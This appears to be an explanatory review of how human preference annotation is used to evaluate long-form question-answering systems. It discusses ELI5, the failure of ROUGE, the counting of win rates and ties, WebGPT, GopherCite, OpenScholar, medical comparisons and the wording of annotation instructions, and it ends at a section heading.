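# Human preference annotation for evaluating long-form question answering: how it is done, whether evidence helps, and what limits its scale

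## Why long answers are judged by human preference

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more. A system may write from what its language model learned in training, or it may search for documents first and write from those. Older question-answering tests asked for a name, a date or a phrase copied from a passage, so a program could mark the reply by matching it against an answer key. Paragraphs can't be marked this way, because two good explanations of the same thing can share hardly any wording. Researchers therefore usually compare two systems by showing a person an answer from each and asking which is better. This is called human preference annotation, and the person judging, whether a volunteer or a paid expert, is called an annotator.

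Researchers define long-form question answering somewhat differently. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes an OpenAI system that browses the web before answering, defines it only as giving a paragraph-length answer to an open-ended question. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) includes the search for documents in the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) has the strictest definition, which requires a single, well-defined need for information that takes several sentences of explanation or reasoning to meet, and excludes requests for advice, opinions and questions that a single fact would answer. Its five annotators still disagreed about which questions qualified. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 on a first batch and 0.55 on a harder one after the definition was revised. These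 differences have mattered less in practice than they might have, because much of the work draws its questions from one source.

### The jellyfish question and the ELI5 dataset

That source is a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for explanations that a small child could follow. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) turned the forum into the first large dataset for the task. Their opening example is the question of how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The answer in the dataset, written by a Reddit user, is 327 words long. The user wrote that jellyfish do have a rough nervous system and some innate behaviours, but that they are very simple creatures, most of them short-lived and more than 95% water.

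Fan and colleagues printed three machine answers to the same question. One system could only copy sentences from web pages. It gave a fair account of the nerve net, a loose ring of neurons around the rim of the bell, but began by dismissing "these hypotheses" without having mentioned any. A plain language model gave a circular answer about how nerves and muscles are alike and different. The third system, trained on several writing tasks at once, wrote readable sentences that alternated between sense and nonsense. If the Reddit answer is included, the worst of the four is easy to pick, but the best is harder to choose because the copied passage has plenty of anatomy and the Reddit answer reads like one person explaining something to another.

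To build the ELI5 dataset, Fan and colleagues took threads posted up to July 2018 and kept about 272,000 in which the question and at least one answer each had at least two more upvotes than downvotes. They used the highest-voted answer to each question as its reference answer. A reference answer is a human-written answer supplied with the question, used either as an alternative for judges to compare with the machine's answer or as a key for marking it. Using only one is a convention, since 63% of the threads had at least one other answer that passed the same vote test. The reference answers average 130 words, compared with 14 in MS MARCO, an earlier dataset of search-engine questions, and about three in SQuAD, where answers are spans of Wikipedia text. Nearly half of the ELI5 questions contain a "why" and more than a quarter a "how".

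Each question also comes with a support document for systems to use in writing an answer. Fan and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages, excluding Reddit, for the 100 pages most relevant to each question. Because these pages came to a few hundred thousand words per question, far more than the models of 2019 could process, they selected only some of the sentences. They scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving rare words more weight, and kept the 15 best with one neighbouring sentence on either side. The resulting documents averaged 858 words. After reading 500 examples, they judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. Of the support documents, 92% contained relevant information, but only 65% contained a complete answer. For about a third of the questions, the support document would therefore not be enough to check a full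 answer.

The dataset has another flaw that affects any score measured on it. Fan and colleagues tried to keep the test questions unlike the training questions, again by comparing words. Krishna and colleagues paired 300 of the held-out questions with similar ones from the training set and asked crowdworkers whether the two were the same question. At least 81% of the held-out questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so a model can do well on them by reproducing an answer from training.

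### Why counting shared words failed

Fan and colleagues asked people to compare answers, but they also used an automatic score, ROUGE, which for some years determined the public ranking of systems. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, devised it for summaries and estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at one yearly contest would take more than 3,000 hours of work. ROUGE-L, the variant relevant here, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the candidate answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. The score combines recall, which is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision, which is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the candidate.

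Lin illustrates the method with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three of the reference's four words in order (police, the, gunman) and scores 0.75. The candidate "the gunman kill police" shares only two in order and scores 0.5. Lin presents this as an advantage over counting adjacent word pairs, which gives both candidates the same score. But the example also shows a weakness, because a sentence that swaps killer and victim still scores 0.5, the same as "the gunman police killed", which does not swap them.

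With 130 words of free explanation in place of four, the trouble grows. Krishna and colleagues built a system that reached the top of the public ELI5 ranking, and then asked what the ranking was worth by scoring texts that nobody would accept as answers. They also scored human answers against other human answers to the same question. The results on the held-out validation questions, on a scale of 0 to 100, were these:

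| Text offered as the answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system that retrieves documents | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |
| The human answer that best matched another human answer | 26.2 |

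Under automatic scoring, copying out the question five times beat two serious systems, and the new system beat the longest human answer. Because these scores were not a meaningful measure of quality, Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers the system's answer and the longest human answer side by side, in random order. The volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%, and called the rest a tie. They explained afterwards that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one of them eventually went off topic.

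Length is part of the explanation. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to the first tenth, the score fell from 24.4 to 17.4, while keeping half of each answer gave 23.4. Repeating the first tenth to the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so length does not explain everything. The larger cause is that an open question has too many good answers. If the question is what causes traffic, a reply about junctions and a reply about how braking spreads backwards through a queue might both be right but share few words.

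The human scores in the table are low partly because Reddit users can read the answers already posted and often try to add something different, which reduces the overlap between human answers. Even so, the best-matching human answers scored higher than the system's. This caveat does not apply to the copied question's score.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) later tested ROUGE on 419 pairs from the *Hurdles* study, each with one human and one machine answer. People had preferred the answer with the higher ROUGE score in 43% of pairs, which is below chance. The figures were 46% for BERTScore and 42% for BLEURT, two scores that use neural networks to compare meaning as well as wording. On the other sets of overall preferences that Xu and colleagues collected, ROUGE did slightly better than chance, at 52% to 58%. Fan and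 colleagues had already found ROUGE useful for ranking models of the same general design, but warned that it could not compare a system that writes its own sentences with one that copies them.

### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

The volunteers in that test made pairwise comparisons, judging which of two answers to the same question was better. Some studies force a choice, and others allow a tie when the annotator cannot choose between the two. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one source of answers wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Of the volunteers' 203 ratings, the system won 29, the human answer won 138, and 36 were ties. The system's win rate is therefore (29 + 18) / 203, or 23%, the figure Nakano and colleagues later quoted when they compared their own system with this one. Excluding ties would give 29 / 167, or 17%. Because the same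 judgments can produce noticeably different win rates, a win rate means little without knowing how ties were counted.

The case for asking annotators to compare answers, rather than score each one out of five, predates long-form question answering. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) ran a large evaluation of translated sentences and found problems with the usual five-point scales. The judges had no instructions on how many grammatical errors separate "good" English from "non-native", so many of them made up their own rules or used the scale to rank the translations. The organisers then decided to try asking for rankings directly. According to the summary in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), annotators in 2007 took longer to score translations than to rank them, and agreed with each other less on the scores. *Beyond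 User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of chatbots, argues that scoring requires an annotator to apply the same standard to every item, while a comparison only has to make sense for the two items in view. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, add that annotators who compare don't need to learn a precise definition of each criterion, which helps when there is no single correct answer.

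These are sensible arguments, but the measurements behind them come from short material. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, found that a comparison took 25 seconds and a rating 31, a difference it describes as too small to matter much in practice. A sentence or a gesture is over in moments, but an annotator who compares two long answers has to read both and remember the first while reading the second. The volunteers in the *Hurdles* study did not find this easy, especially when an answer was partly right and then contradicted or repeated itself. Comparing may still be easier than scoring at that length, but the evidence from translation and gestures does not settle the question.

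A comparison also doesn't record how good either answer is. Annotators told Krishna and colleagues that in some pairs both answers were very good and in others both were very poor, but the recorded choice looks the same either way. The copied passage about jellyfish would surely beat the one that loops between nerves and muscles, yet a child who read it might understand no more than before. A win rate places a system above or below a particular rival but does not establish that anyone should rely on its answers.

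### What "gold standard" means here

Researchers use "gold" in two senses. A "gold answer" is the reference answer, the one with the most votes on Reddit. They call human evaluation the "gold standard" because they judge other evaluation methods against it. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe human evaluation as still the gold standard for long texts, because automatic scores work poorly on them.

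Researchers use human judgments to evaluate both question-answering systems and the automatic judges that might take over the work. In 2004, Lin tested ROUGE by how closely it tracked scores from human assessors, which he called the ground truth. Xu and colleagues counted a metric as correct when it chose the same answer as the annotator. Hwang and colleagues describe validating language-model judges against human pairwise preferences as standard practice for the newest systems, which search the web and write whole reports. There is no further check on the human preferences themselves, so if annotators tend to favor fluent, confident mistakes, a judge with the same tendency will look accurate.

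Much therefore depends on how carefully people collect these preferences. Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers that used human evaluation on long texts, and only about half included their annotation guidelines or justified the qualities they asked annotators to judge. Human evaluation is also becoming less common. At ACL, a leading conference on language technology, Mei and colleagues counted it in 192 of 289 papers on long-form generation in 2023 (66%) and 351 of 806 in 2025 (44%).

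How much weight human preferences deserve depends first on what annotators are asked. A single overall choice is simple to collect, but Xu and colleagues found that even experts disagreed over it because they weighed qualities such as completeness and accuracy differently. It is also uncertain whether showing annotators evidence helps. Nakano and colleagues showed annotators the passages a system had quoted, so that they could judge its accuracy without researching the subject themselves. But Xu and colleagues doubt that people outside a field can tell whether such passages are sound or even relevant.

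Human preference annotation scales badly because each judgment takes time and the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of systems. Annotators in the *Hurdles* study needed about two minutes for a pair of answers, and the experts Hwang and colleagues hired needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. A complete comparison pairs every system with every other, so three systems make three pairs and ten systems make 45.

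## Choosing the answer to compare against

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator has to choose what to compare the model's answer with. The same model can win easily against one set of answers and lose to another, and what a win means depends on which set was used.

The cheapest human-written answer to compare against is one that already exists. For questions from Reddit, this is normally the reply with the most votes, so a win shows that annotators preferred the model's answer to one that a volunteer wrote and forum readers liked. Researchers can also pay people to write new answers with the same tools and instructions as the model, and a win then shows that the model did the job better than those people did. Specialists in the subject should write stronger answers, although the model is still only competing with what they wrote in the time available. Researchers can instead use another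 model's answer. A win then shows which model annotators prefer, but both models' answers may be worse than anything a competent person would write.

### Losing to the forum

In 2019, Fan and colleagues compared their models' answers with Reddit's top-voted answers. Crowdworkers read a question with two answers and chose the one they preferred, considering both readability and accuracy. Three people judged each pair. They preferred the Reddit answer to each model's answer in at least 85.5% of cases (the abstract says over 86%). Some comparisons between models were much closer. The best model, the multi-task system from the jellyfish example, won only 57% of its comparisons with the system that copied sentences.

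The gap is so wide that the Reddit answer didn't need to be particularly good. Comparing the models with almost any sensible human explanation would have shown that they were far behind.

Krishna and colleagues used questions with about 12 answers each, all written by humans, and compared their system's answer with the longest human answer rather than the one with the most votes. Their system had the 23% win rate mentioned earlier, which counts each tie as half a win.

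The same study also tested a version of the system that chose its words more freely. It won 49 comparisons, lost 203 and tied 31, for a win rate of (49 + 15.5) / 283, or 23% again. Without ties, the freer version is slightly ahead, at 19% against 17%. But when volunteers compared the two versions directly, they judged the more cautious one better at answering the question in 65 cases and worse in 48, with 46 ties, for a win rate of 55%. These differences are small and may be noise. Still, it is hard to tell two weak systems apart when the human answers they are compared against win most of the time.

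### WebGPT's two opponents

WebGPT was the first system in this line of work to win more often than it lost. Nakano and colleagues compared its answers with two sets of human-written answers. In both tests, the best version of the system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one scored highest by a second model trained on human comparisons, and a tie counted as half a win.

The first test compared WebGPT's answers with those of "demonstrators", contractors who had researched the questions in the same text-based browser as the model and collected quotations to support what they wrote. They spent about 15 minutes on each answer on average. The annotators followed the detailed rating procedure that Nakano and colleagues had used to collect training data. WebGPT's win rate was 56%.

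The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, and WebGPT's win rate was 69%. Since Reddit answers rarely have citations, Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions, and gave them about a page of guidance instead. The contractors had to look up any claim that was not obvious to them, and say which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the asker. An answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable as the current US president.

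The demonstrators may have written better answers than Reddit users, but the 13-point difference doesn't establish this, because the annotators, the instructions and the references changed along with the comparison answers.

The comparison with earlier work has a similar problem. Nakano and colleagues describe 69% as a substantial improvement on the 23% from the *Hurdles* study, while noting that the earlier system used much less computing power. The improvement was surely large, but the 46-point difference also reflects two changes in the evaluation. The earlier system was compared with the longest human answer and WebGPT with the most popular one, and the judges changed from volunteers, mostly computer science students, to paid contractors.

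Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the test against demonstrators, for four reasons:

- **Fact-checking.** Without references, it is hard to judge whether an answer is accurate. A search engine helps, but the judgment often needs expertise. Answers from WebGPT and the demonstrators both came with references.
- **Objectivity.** When annotators have only minimal instructions, nobody knows what criteria they used to choose. Detailed instructions make the choices more consistent and easier to interpret.
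- **Blinding.** An annotator should not know which answer came from the machine. Removing the citations did not remove the difference in style between WebGPT and Reddit, whereas WebGPT and the demonstrators wrote in similar styles. Some Reddit answers also contained links, which the contractors had orders not to follow, and this may have counted against those answers.
- **Answer intent.** People go to the forum for original, simplified explanations, and Nakano and colleagues did not want annotators to judge answers on those qualities. Many questions there also attract only a few low-effort answers.

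The blinding argument is good and applies to almost every later comparison with human answers. The point about intent can be argued both ways. If people on the forum want a simple explanation in someone's own words, an annotator who gives no credit for that may reject the answer the asker would have liked best. The contractors did have to say which answer was easier to follow, but their instructions didn't include the forum's purpose.

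Nakano and colleagues ran the second test because they were worried about ecological validity, which is whether a test result carries over to ordinary life. Real users might not judge answers by the detailed criteria used in the first test. There, the demonstrators wrote to much the same criteria that the annotators used for judging, and the model had learned from judgments made in the same way. That is fair to both sides, but a reader who has never seen the criteria might choose differently. The contractors in the second test were closer to such a reader, although they were still paid to judge and hadn't asked the questions themselves.

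The first test is therefore better evidence of whether the system could match the demonstrators at their job, as its designers defined that job. The comparison was still slightly uneven, because WebGPT submitted the best of 64 attempts and a demonstrator submitted one.

### When the human answer stops being a ceiling

When human answers were winning 86% of comparisons, a rising win rate for models meant that they were getting closer to the level of those answers. Once a model wins more than half, the human answers no longer serve as a target, and a higher win rate may mean either that the model has improved or that the human answers were written carelessly. The same model could easily have quite different win rates in two studies if one compared it with Reddit replies typed in two minutes and the other with answers that took an hour to research. In the study by Xu and colleagues, domain experts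 preferred GPT-3's answers to human ones 61.8% of the time, and those human answers were replies from Reddit.

Results from OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations, show how quickly a human answer can stop being the standard to reach. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* that doctors in early tests could improve on answers from September 2024 models, but the newer GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' own responses. These scores are not preferences, because GPT-4.1 produced them by marking each answer against a list of criteria.

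Giving the human writers more time does not necessarily restore it. In HealthBench Professional, a harder version of the test, physicians had unlimited time and internet access. Their answers scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in a product that OpenAI built for clinicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it, but about a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for models. The scores don't show how much time the physicians used, and some may have spent only a few minutes on an answer.

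### Expert answers in science and medicine

*OpenScholar* (2024), which describes a system that searches scientific papers and writes answers with citations, is unusual in reporting how long its human writers took. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, physics and biomedicine wrote 108 questions that each needed several papers to answer, and then answered them. They could use search engines but not language models, and writing a question and its answer took 56 minutes on average.

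Sixteen experts then compared the human answers with answers from three systems. Twelve of the sixteen had also written answers for the study, but nobody judged a reply to their own question. Each judgment took about five minutes. The results were these, with the last column added to match the way Nakano and colleagues counted ties:

| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
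| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 39% |
| OpenScholar with a small open model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 57% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 73% |

When a version of this work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, the University of Washington announced that scientists had preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 51% of the time. That figure seems to come from the table's second row. If so, the scientists preferred the experts' answers in only 37% of cases, not 49%, and called the rest ties. Counted WebGPT's way, the small model's 51% becomes 57%, almost exactly WebGPT's result against its demonstrators. The two results have little else in common, because WebGPT's demonstrators spent a quarter of an hour on an everyday question, while OpenScholar's experts spent nearly an hour on a question in their own research field.

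The experts preferred the human answers to those of GPT-4o without search more often than not, even though GPT-4o's answers scored higher for organisation. This is reassuring about the judges, because someone in a hurry might have chosen the smoother answer. GPT-4o's answers covered less of the subject, and when it was asked for references, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist.

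Length is a more serious problem. OpenScholar's answers were 2.0 times as long as the human ones with the small model and 2.4 times as long with GPT-4o, and the experts who explained their choices mentioned coverage most often. To test how much of the advantage came from length, *OpenScholar* reports a second comparison on 50 of the questions. GPT-4o condensed the longer system's answers to about 333 words, close to the human average, and experts judged them again. The condensed answers won or tied in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full answers, which were more than twice as long. Some wins may have become ties, which a combined figure would hide, but length alone doesn't explain the result.

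So an hour's work by a young specialist did not reliably beat the better systems. That hour is a meaningful standard, since many people with a research question would be glad to have it, but it is much less time than the weeks a researcher might spend on a published literature review.

In medicine, the result has depended heavily on who was judging. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared written responses to eye cases by AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with responses by the people who wrote the cases. Doctors who did not know which response was which preferred AMIE's in 52.7% of pairs and the human one in 47.3%. Consultants, the most senior group, chose AMIE in only 36% of comparisons, while fellows chose it in 55% and residents, who are still in training, in 67%.

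This has at least two possible explanations. Consultants may notice mistakes that residents miss. They may also be used to the brief, selective way experienced doctors write, while residents may value having everything spelled out. A win rate can't distinguish between them. The same raters, still without knowing the source, also scored both responses on five qualities, and AMIE scored higher on all five, often by a wide margin. They judged its proposed investigations appropriate in 88.7% of cases, against 56.0% for the human author's.

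*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) also found that physicians' responses were rated below AI responses, though it used scores rather than choices between pairs. It tested Healink, a system of cooperating AI agents that helps patients after they leave hospital. Sixteen physicians from six specialties scored responses to 85 cases without knowing who had written them, giving up to three points each for accuracy and completeness. All four versions of the system had a higher combined score than the physicians' responses. The difference in accuracy was fairly small (an average of 2.45 for Healink and 2.28 for the physicians), and several AI responses were less accurate than the physician's response to the same case. More of the advantage came from completeness, as one would expect if the physicians writing the responses were short of time, since a busy doctor is more likely to leave out useful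 information than to write something false.

### Whether annotators can tell which answer is human

Most of these studies hid the source of each answer, but an answer's style could still reveal it. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) checked whether hiding the source had worked. It compared differential diagnoses, which are reasoned lists of the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms, from a system called CaBot and from experts who had discussed difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five physicians tried to tell whether each text came from a person or a machine.

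The physicians identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26%). If they had seen no difference between the texts, they should have been right about half the time, so some feature of the writing must have consistently misled them. One physician found "Human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the expert's. In the trials where they gave quality ratings, the physicians also rated CaBot's texts higher. Blinding kept them from knowing the source, but they still had beliefs about it. If any of them were inclined to favour a fellow doctor, that bias would usually have benefited CaBot.

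Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found by contrast that people could tell model answers from human ones. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and had language models answer some of the same questions. In one condition the model answered directly, in another it first saw a real answer as an example, and in a third a revision step rewrote passages that explained too much. A hundred annotators compared these answers with real ones and chose which seemed more likely to be by a person and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

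| Model's answer | Judged the more human | Preferred | 95% confidence interval for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 6.7% | 60.4% | 52.0–68.3% |
| Written after seeing a real answer | 25.4% | 63.4% | 55.0–71.1% |
| Revised to explain less | 31.1% | 67.4% | 59.0–74.8% |

For the direct answers, annotators identified the human writer in 93% of pairs but still preferred the machine's answer in 60%. They must therefore have preferred an answer they thought was machine-written in more than half of the pairs, so any prejudice against machine writing was too weak to decide most choices. Preference for the machine's answers rose modestly when they were made more convincingly human, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the rise may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also point out that asking both questions together may have influenced the replies, because thinking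 about which answer is human may change how an annotator judges the pair.

In 2026, these models won 60% of comparisons with forum answers, whereas WebGPT had won 69% five years earlier. Models have improved greatly since then, so the explanation must lie in the tests. Choosing the answer one would like or endorse is a different task from choosing the one that would help the person who asked. The forum answers also differed. WebGPT faced only the most popular answer to each question, while Zhang and colleagues drew theirs from a benchmark with one answer from each of four levels of votes per question. This should have made the 2026 test easier for the models.

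A win over the top-voted answer may be weak evidence of how a model's answer would do on the forum itself, because people judging a pair for a study may not choose the way people vote while browsing. On the study's three sites, answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and more strikingly expressed, and contained slightly less explicit reasoning. Models asked to write answers that would attract more votes added more reasoning, yet annotators preferred the models' answers.

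### Another model as the opponent

Comparing one model with another avoids the problem of human effort and is by far the best way to test a single change. Krishna and colleagues did this to test whether their system used the documents it retrieved. They gave one copy of the system the Wikipedia passages its search had selected and another copy random passages. Volunteers preferred the answers from the selected passages in 40% of cases and those from the random passages in 33%, with 27% tied. In a version that sampled words more freely, the answers from the random passages were preferred, 37% to 31%. The system evidently made little use of what it retrieved. Comparing each copy with a human answer would hardly have shown this, because both would have lost badly.

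Comparing against an answer that nearly always loses is no more useful for ranking systems than comparing against one that nearly always wins, and some medical evaluations no longer use a human answer at all. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. They made 1,156 comparisons, with ties allowed, on 620 real questions that physicians had asked in the course of their work. The results can rank the four systems but can't show whether a physician would have given a better answer.

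Comparing many models also makes it easier to study style. When every machine answer is long and every human answer is short, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of length from the effect of the source, which is why *OpenScholar* needed new, shorter answers. The two can be separated when some models write long answers and others write short ones. *MedArena* (2026), which collected clinicians' preferences between models, found that preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and rejected ones 3,804. Bold text and lists also affected preferences. After a statistical correction for these features, length no longer had a clear effect of its own, and the models' ratings hardly changed (the correlation between ratings before and after was 0.96). Even so, the model in first place fell to third, and the one in second place moved up to first.

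This kind of test cannot provide a minimum standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) used 26,804 blinded choices by clinicians between answers from 13 models, and separate ratings from −2 to +2, where any negative score marks a clinically meaningful failure. It concluded that preference is a poor guide to safety.

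## Wording the task: one overall choice or several separate ratings

The gap between preference and safety in that last study was visible only because the clinicians had also rated answers separately. Their preferences alone would not have shown how much safety had counted in the choice. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much to leave to the annotator. The evaluator can ask which answer is better, all things considered, to get an overall preference, or ask about accuracy, completeness or coherence one at a time to get aspect ratings. Most studies do some of both, and the wording can change which system wins.

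### Three questions, one with priority

Krishna and colleagues asked their volunteers which answer in each pair dealt with the question better, which was more coherent or less repetitive, and which was more factually correct. They did not ask about overall quality, so the first of these served as the overall judgment.

The three questions did not always favour the same system. When volunteers compared the cautious version of the system with the one that chose its words more freely, the results were these, with a tie counting as half a win in the last column:

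| Question | Cautious version | Freer version | Tie | Cautious version's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question better | 65 | 48 | 46 | 55% |
| More coherent | 42 | 79 | 37 | 38% |
| More factually correct and sensible | 47 | 58 | 52 | 46% |

An evaluator would have picked the freer version if asking only about coherence and the cautious one if asking only about relevance. The gap in coherence is too wide to be chance, but the gap in relevance could be. The third question also combines two qualities, so a volunteer who noticed that an answer made perfect sense but was wrong had no way to record it.

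Some volunteers had little time, so Krishna and colleagues asked them to prioritize the first question over the other two. This meant more ratings for the main result but fewer for the others. In the comparison with the longest human answer, the first question received 203 ratings, coherence 108 and factual correctness 86. When the volunteers compared answers written from relevant and from random documents, the cautious version's answers received 193 ratings on the first question but only 22 and 21 on the other two. That was too few to support a conclusion, although factual correctness is among the things an evaluator would most want to know about when testing whether documents help.

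### Seven steps for one rating

The WebGPT project had paid contractors and could ask for much more. For each pair of answers, Nakano and colleagues designed this procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is.
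5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they contain, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

Every comparison used a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". For the final rating, Nakano and colleagues told contractors to use their own judgment but gave them a rough order of priority. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then other helpful information. The answer's coherence and any citation errors came fourth, and irrelevant material came last unless there was a great deal of it.

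This order reflects a strong view of what makes an answer good. A contractor who followed it strictly would prefer a thin answer with a source for every claim to a full answer with one unsourced claim. Someone who had asked the question out of curiosity might well prefer the full answer.

For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required contractors to complete every step in only 10% of tasks, and in the rest only the final rating was compulsory. Towards the end, they also made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every task. Some final ratings may therefore have been given without a careful check of each claim.

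The final rating was also the only one the WebGPT team used in training. Having the model predict some of the other ratings as well did not make it significantly better at predicting which answer contractors would prefer, which suggests that the separate ratings added little to the overall one. However, the test measured only how well the model predicted overall preferences, so it could not show whether the separate ratings would have made WebGPT's answers more accurate.

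Nakano and colleagues also simplified the final rating by merging "much better" with "better", so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use stored information about a person, provides some evidence of what this loses. Participants chose between two responses on a similar five-point scale and repeated 75 of the comparisons in a second session. They chose the same side again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better", which is not much above chance.

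With so few repeats, the difference could be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers reached the opposite conclusion to Nakano and colleagues and tested their models only on the "much better" choices. This gives cleaner data but removes the close calls, which matter most when two systems are nearly equal. WebGPT's milder option was "better" rather than "slightly better", so its contractors may have been surer when they chose it.

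The instructions for the comparison with Reddit were shorter. They covered only accuracy, coherence and usefulness, and did not rank them by priority. Occasionally a task showed only one answer, which the contractor rated from "very bad" to "very good". The instructions defined "bad" as about as helpful as no answer and "very bad" as worse than no answer, for instance because it was misleading.

### Two boxes to tick before choosing

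In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had raters judge two answers separately before choosing the one they preferred. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, gives a short answer with a passage quoted word for word from a web page. Raters ticked one box if an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and another if it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

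Raters can tick just one of the two boxes, plausible or supported. Asked to name the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite chose the cathedral and quoted a passage identifying it as a Roman Catholic church and a historic monument. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, presumably because the passage has nothing about fame. Asked whether Tor websites get free domains, GopherCite answered that they use pseudo-domain names ending in ".onion". Raters judged this supported but not a plausible reply, since the question was about cost.

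If only one of the two answers had both boxes ticked, the rater had to prefer it. Otherwise the rater chose freely, with guidance to favor answers that were helpful, used natural English and required less reading. WebGPT's contractors could depart from their rough order of priority, but this rule fixed the most important trade-off before the rater saw any answers. This makes the preferences easier to interpret, but nobody can use them to measure how much people care about support, because the instructions set its priority.

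Raters who couldn't choose could say that both answers were good and nearly identical, that both were bad and nearly identical, or that they were unsure. Unlike a plain tie, the first two options show whether the answers were good or bad, and the boxes give similar information about pairs with a winner. Menick and colleagues could therefore report that 67% of GopherCite's answers to a selection of ELI5 questions were both plausible and supported.

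They also made more use of the separate judgments in training than the WebGPT team did. They trained the system to imitate answers with both boxes ticked, and trained the model that scored new answers to predict whether each box was ticked as well as which answer was preferred.

To compare GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers, Menick and colleagues had to change the instructions. They merged each GopherCite answer and its quotation into one passage of ordinary text, so that answers from the two sources would look alike, and dropped the question about support. The secondary criteria had told raters to favour answers that required less reading, but the new ones told them to favour detailed answers, unless the detail became a burden. Raters were also told to favour answers that convinced them but not to look anything up, so a confident but wrong answer could do well.

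### When the parts do not add up to the whole

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, tried to make long answers easier to judge by choosing questions with several correct answers. One example is "Who ruled France in 1830?", a year when a revolution replaced one king with another. A good reply has to name both kings and explain why there are two. Judges can therefore count how many interpretations of the question a reply resolves, which they can't do for a question like "What causes traffic?"

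Alongside this count, Stelmakh and colleagues compared answers in pairs on comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression. An answer received one point for a win and half a point for a tie. They judged the answers themselves, without knowing where each one came from. The answers came from four automatic and two human sources, and each source appeared in 45 comparisons.

One source returned the top Wikipedia passage from a search, and another was a language model that wrote a new answer from that passage. The copied passage scored higher on comprehensiveness (20 points to 16.5) and fluency (19 to 17.5) but lower on overall impression (17 to 18.5). Stelmakh and colleagues attribute this kind of mismatch to length, since the copied passages averaged 197 words and the written answers 63. Brevity did not count towards comprehensiveness or fluency. Their explanation is reasonable, although a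 lead of 1.5 points in 45 comparisons is too small to show that the order really reversed.

The results for a third source, the same language model working from memory without a passage, are more convincing. It scored 16 points on comprehensiveness, almost the same as the version with a passage, and 14.5 on fluency. But it scored only 9.5 on overall impression, about half as many as the version with a passage, probably because its answers were less accurate. They resolved 8.4% of the interpretations correctly, compared with 25.7% for the version with a passage, and neither comprehensiveness nor fluency covers whether an answer is right. An overall question can therefore capture a quality that the separate ratings omit.

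### The case against a single overall choice

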